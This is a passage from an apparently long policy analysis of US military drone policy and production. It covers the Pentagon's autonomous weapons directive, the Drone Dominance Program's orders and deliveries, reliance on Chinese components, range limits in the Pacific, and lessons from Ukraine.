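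The Pentagon's previous policy on autonomous weapons never used the phrase "human in the loop," according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 revision doesn't require a person to approve every shot or limit how many machines one person may supervise.

The directive's requirements depend mainly on who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human input, generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only what a person has selected, doesn't need this approval. Swarmer's system would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the operator marks the targets and the software only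 divides up the attack. A swarm that searched an area and chose its own targets would probably count as autonomous.

The directive also requires a weapon to stop or get more input from its operator if it can't finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A swarm that has lost its link can only stop, so its supervisor has to set the targets and limits before launch. Even with a working link, a supervisor who has 30 seconds per drone may approve whatever the software suggests, and the directive doesn't define how much judgment is enough to count as "appropriate".

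In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The update was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished it. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defense bill would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Supervision and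 manual control both need a working communications link, but the Pentagon wants swarms largely for places where it expects to lose that link.

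## Whether American industry can build and replace the drones

A war steadily uses up the drones a military has bought. Suppose a force starts with 3,000 drones and loses 100 a day. Its stock would last 30 days. To keep the stock steady, factories would have to deliver 3,000 replacements a month, matching the original order every month until the war ends.

Factories also take time to increase production. If output rises evenly from zero to 3,000 a month over six months, they build 9,000 drones in that time while the force loses 18,000. To avoid running out, the force would need to start with 9,000 drones, three times the stock in the example. Replicator's public target, which it probably missed, was a total, not a monthly rate.

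### How many drones each country builds

China dominates civilian drone sales. In March 2026 Senator Roger Wicker said it had captured more than 90% of the global market for small non-military drones, according to the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). The Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* puts the share of one Chinese company, DJI, at 76% of the global commercial market, based on figures from about early 2025. Neither figure includes military drones.

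Civilian sales matter in a war because they pay for efficient factories. DJI uses injection molding, in which heated plastic fills a reusable mold. A hypothetical $100,000 set of molds would add $50 to the cost of each drone in a run of 2,000, but $1 in a run of 100,000. According to the Hoover Institution, the American military market is too small to justify the investment.

No good public total exists for American military drone output. The closest substitute is the tracker for the Drone Dominance Program, which Hegseth started in July 2025 to buy small one-way attack drones. The program holds contests called Gauntlets, in which troops fly competing models and the Pentagon orders from the winners. The first was for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using the drone's camera feed. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*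 (Roblin, 2026) reports the tracker's numbers more than five months after that contest. For comparison, Travis Metz, the program's manager, estimated Ukraine's 2025 output at the Senate hearing, and *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies* (Greenberg, 2026) gives Ukraine's plan for 2026.

| What the figure counts | Drones | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian output, all types | About 4.5 million | 2025 |
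| Ukrainian planned output | 7 million | 2026 |
| First Drone Dominance round, ordered | 22,320 | 25 August 2026 |
| First Drone Dominance round, delivered | 13,440 | 25 August 2026 |

The American deliveries come to roughly 2,500 a month, which wouldn't quite replace the losses in the example. Ukraine built about 375,000 a month in 2025, or 150 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair because the tracker leaves out everything American companies sold elsewhere, but those sales don't come close to explaining the gap. The tracker also doesn't measure only American factories, since some of the winning companies are Ukrainian or have Ukrainian partners.

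### Motors, batteries and electronics

A factory can finish only as many drones as its scarcest part allows. A quadcopter needs four motors, so 3,000 replacements a month would take 12,000 motors.

The Commerce Department found that many American manufacturers depend heavily on foreign motors, lithium-ion batteries and electronic speed controllers, the circuits that regulate the motors. It also doubted that the industry could produce enough in a war, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026), a proclamation of 13 August. The administration needed such a finding to impose tariffs under the law it used, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Berg, 2026), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, also describes heavy dependence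 on Chinese components and limited American capacity.

Estimates of the number of American motor makers vary widely. At the March hearing Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who was seeking help for ePropelled, a company in her state of New Hampshire, said it was the only one. In June, War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026) counted 16 rotor and motor companies, but that count includes companies that make only rotors and relies partly on companies' own statements that they meet the Pentagon's rules. The number of companies also gives little idea of output, and Metz told the committee that ePropelled was not yet producing at scale.

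Batteries are a more serious weakness because China controls most of the processing of battery minerals and cells. Its peacetime sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024 forced the company to ration batteries to its customers. In late 2025, DefenseScoop quoted a warning that a war that closed the sea lanes would also cut American factories off from Chinese motors. Mittal's work on counter-drone ammunition describes a similar bottleneck, in which a shortage of one type of battery holds up production of the whole round.

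Congress is already restricting some of the parts that China could cut off. A contracting bar linked to CATL, a Chinese battery maker, took effect on 30 June 2026, and the Pentagon will be barred from buying any of its batteries from October 2027, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*. The August proclamation adds a 25% tariff on listed drone components from February 2027, with lower rates for several allies. Companies that build American factories can import parts free of these duties during construction. The delay gives domestic suppliers time to expand, but if they don't expand fast enough, the tariff will make American drones more expensive.

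Some evidence suggests that a ban can work. In 2020, the Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese flight stacks, the hardware and software that fly the aircraft. According to War on the Rocks, 17 American companies now make flight stacks, and the field is strong. But this took up to six years, and a flight stack is partly software, which is much easier to copy in large numbers than a motor or a battery.

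### Why the first large order ran late

The Pentagon wanted half of the first Drone Dominance order within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By late August the vendors had delivered 60%, and only three of the eleven had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of legally acceptable parts, including motors and batteries.

He is probably right about at least some of the parts, but motors and batteries may not have been the main problem in this round. In their prepared testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) expected to start excluding motors and batteries from China and other restricted countries in the second round. If vendors could still use them in the first round, the second order will be the harder test.

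Inspection adds to the delay. By June, the startup Neros had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, but the military had accepted only 1,040, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). In August, every drone delivered by three other vendors was still awaiting inspection. Roblin notes that inspectors may have found problem components or the paperwork may have been slow. The Pentagon examines new vendors' parts lists and investors as well as their drones. In a war, it would have to inspect much faster or accept more risk.

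There is less evidence on skilled labor. The Hoover Institution expects difficulty finding enough skilled workers for the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, but those are far more complex than a quadcopter. Small drones can still require a lot of labor when production runs are short. Ukrainian companies that can't afford injection molding shape their frames from fiberglass, which takes more work and can therefore lead to a shortage of workers.

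### Whether steady orders can create capacity

Companies won't build factories for orders that may never come. Two months into Replicator, a Boeing executive said suppliers first needed to know how many drones the Pentagon wanted and for how long, according to Defense One's *Can troops with 3D printers save the Pentagon's mass-drone vision?* The executive had good reason to think large orders would bring large output, since Boeing already made tens of thousands of guided-bomb kits a year. But Replicator kept most of its quantities secret and had funding planned for only two years.

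Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, describes Drone Dominance, a plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years. The Pentagon announced in advance that it would buy 30,000 drones from 12 vendors at $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 from five vendors at $2,300 each in the last. Vendors could use the promise of later orders to raise private money, build larger factories and cut their prices.

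Prices have fallen sharply. Owen West told the Senate that the military had been paying $30,000 to $40,000 for a small drone of this kind. The Marine Corps is paying Neros about $2,125 each for roughly 8,000 drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. That is already below the price planned for the final round. Neros, then only about two years old, earned a bonus order for 2,000 more drones by finishing its first order early.

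Performance also improved, with only 24% of drones reaching 10 km in the first contest but all 11 models tested at long distance reaching 15 km in the second. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second group of winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). These results are good evidence that competition and guaranteed orders can produce better, cheaper designs within a year, but weaker evidence about volume, because most of the first winners were late.

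The target has also shrunk. By February 2026 West and Metz were aiming for "over 200,000" drones by January 2028, as much as 40% fewer than the original 340,000, with slightly more money. They may have expected higher prices, though "over 200,000" leaves room for a larger total. The first order is also smaller than the 30,000 Metz gave in a Pentagon release in June, when the program's website listed 20,000.

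If the Pentagon places the second order in full, the total will reach about 82,000 drones, leaving at least 118,000 for the last two rounds. The final contest should be around the autumn of 2027. If drones from that round follow the first round's delivery schedule, they would arrive in early 2028. The program could therefore meet its purchasing goal on time while tens of thousands of drones still lack parts.

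A larger problem is sustaining demand after the money runs out. Two years of orders may not be enough to pay for a battery plant, and the Pentagon is counting on the military services to keep buying from their regular budgets. Training could provide steady demand. Metz told senators that troops would need hundreds of thousands of drones a year for realistic exercises and would use most of them within months of delivery. At $2,000 each, 300,000 drones would cost $600 million a year, a small sum by Pentagon standards. Buying drones for training would keep the factories running without filling warehouses with drones that soon go out of date, but the services would have to choose to fund it over other purchases every year.

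The government could also compete with the companies it is trying to help. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 914*, part of the annual defense law, lets the Army establish SkyFoundry, a drone program, only if the deputy defense secretary certifies that it won't harm the commercial industry. Congress was evidently worried that an Army program might take orders startups need to grow.

The program still depends on foreign expertise. In October 2026 the Pentagon postponed a contest for "bomber" drones, which carry heavier loads, until November because Ukrainian companies were struggling with export controls, shipping times and visas. About half of the 17 invited companies were Ukrainian. At an earlier event in Michigan, one Ukrainian company's drones arrived on the morning they were needed, though the company still qualified for the next stage.

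A month's delay to a contest for up to 1,200 drones shows how much American buyers want designs that have worked in combat, though the setback is minor and has little to do with factories. Metz told senators that the Ukrainian companies had committed to moving their core manufacturing to the United States in the long term. Until they do, some of the new capacity will remain in Ukraine, which is at war and needs most of the drones itself.

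### Whether small drones have the range for the Pacific

Even a factory making millions of small drones might not help much in a war over Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, nearly nine times the distance that the best Drone Dominance models had to fly. Carrying more explosive also shortens a battery-powered drone's range because the extra weight drains the battery faster. A warhead that can destroy a truck may do little damage to a warship. Metz conceded at the hearing that many of the first-person-view models don't suit many missions in the region.

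Replicator's defenders can answer that it was never limited to small drones. It included uncrewed boats, longer-range aircraft and reportedly an underwater vehicle. In 2024, Admiral Paparo described turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold off a Chinese attack for a month, and these systems fit that idea. Small drones would have a role too, because the Marines plan to fight from small islands near Taiwan, where they would need scouts and short-range weapons. The Hoover Institution accepts that quadcopters could be useful near the shore and on land.

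The reply is convincing on range, but it implies a worse production problem. Hicks expected Replicator's systems to cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each. A billion dollars buys 200,000 drones at $5,000 but only 10,000 at $100,000. The Hoover Institution judged that no single company could supply what either Replicator or Paparo's plan required.

The Middle East command received about 1,300 attack drones in the first ten months of 2026, or about 130 a month. At a loss of 100 a day, they would last 13 days. Total production may be higher, since the figure covers only one command, but the example's rate of loss isn't far-fetched. Senator Jack Reed said on 5 March that American forces fighting alongside Israel had used hundreds of one-way attack drones against Iran in several days.

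West argued that spending on small drones also helps build larger ones, because they share batteries, motors and surveillance technology. This is true of some models, but many long-range drones burn fuel, so a new supply of small electric motors won't help them much.

### What Ukraine's experience can teach American producers

The most useful lesson from Ukraine is probably how quickly its manufacturers change their designs. Operators report what has stopped working, and companies modify their drones from month to month. Shaheen heard in Ukraine that some designs changed every two weeks, and complained that the Pentagon's contests were six months apart. Metz replied that the software can change far more often than the aircraft, sometimes overnight. A software update helps against a new jamming method only if the drone already has the right radio and sensors. Drones for the Pacific will be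 larger and may change more slowly, though the Hoover Institution says American production lines may still need monthly adjustments.

Ukraine's experience with training also applies to the United States. Its volunteer units spent eight years learning to use drones before the full-scale invasion of 2022, then taught the rest of the army. Without them, mass-producing drones would have been much less useful.

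Ukraine's prices are harder to copy. It can build a simple attack drone for about $500, largely because it buys Chinese parts. China has kept selling parts to both Ukraine and Russia, but it would have no reason to supply the United States in a war between the United States and China. Ukraine is now trying to reduce its dependence on those parts. Its factories can also supply the front by road, whereas American drones would have to cross an ocean or be in place before the fighting began.

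Local production could shorten that journey. In 2023 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, described an Air Force unit that saw a picture of a drone on a company's website. The company said the drone would be ready in two years, but the unit printed a copy in 48 hours. However, 3D printing mainly produces the frame, so the unit would still need motors and batteries shipped to it. War on the Rocks counts about 36 American suppliers of frames, more than for any other part.
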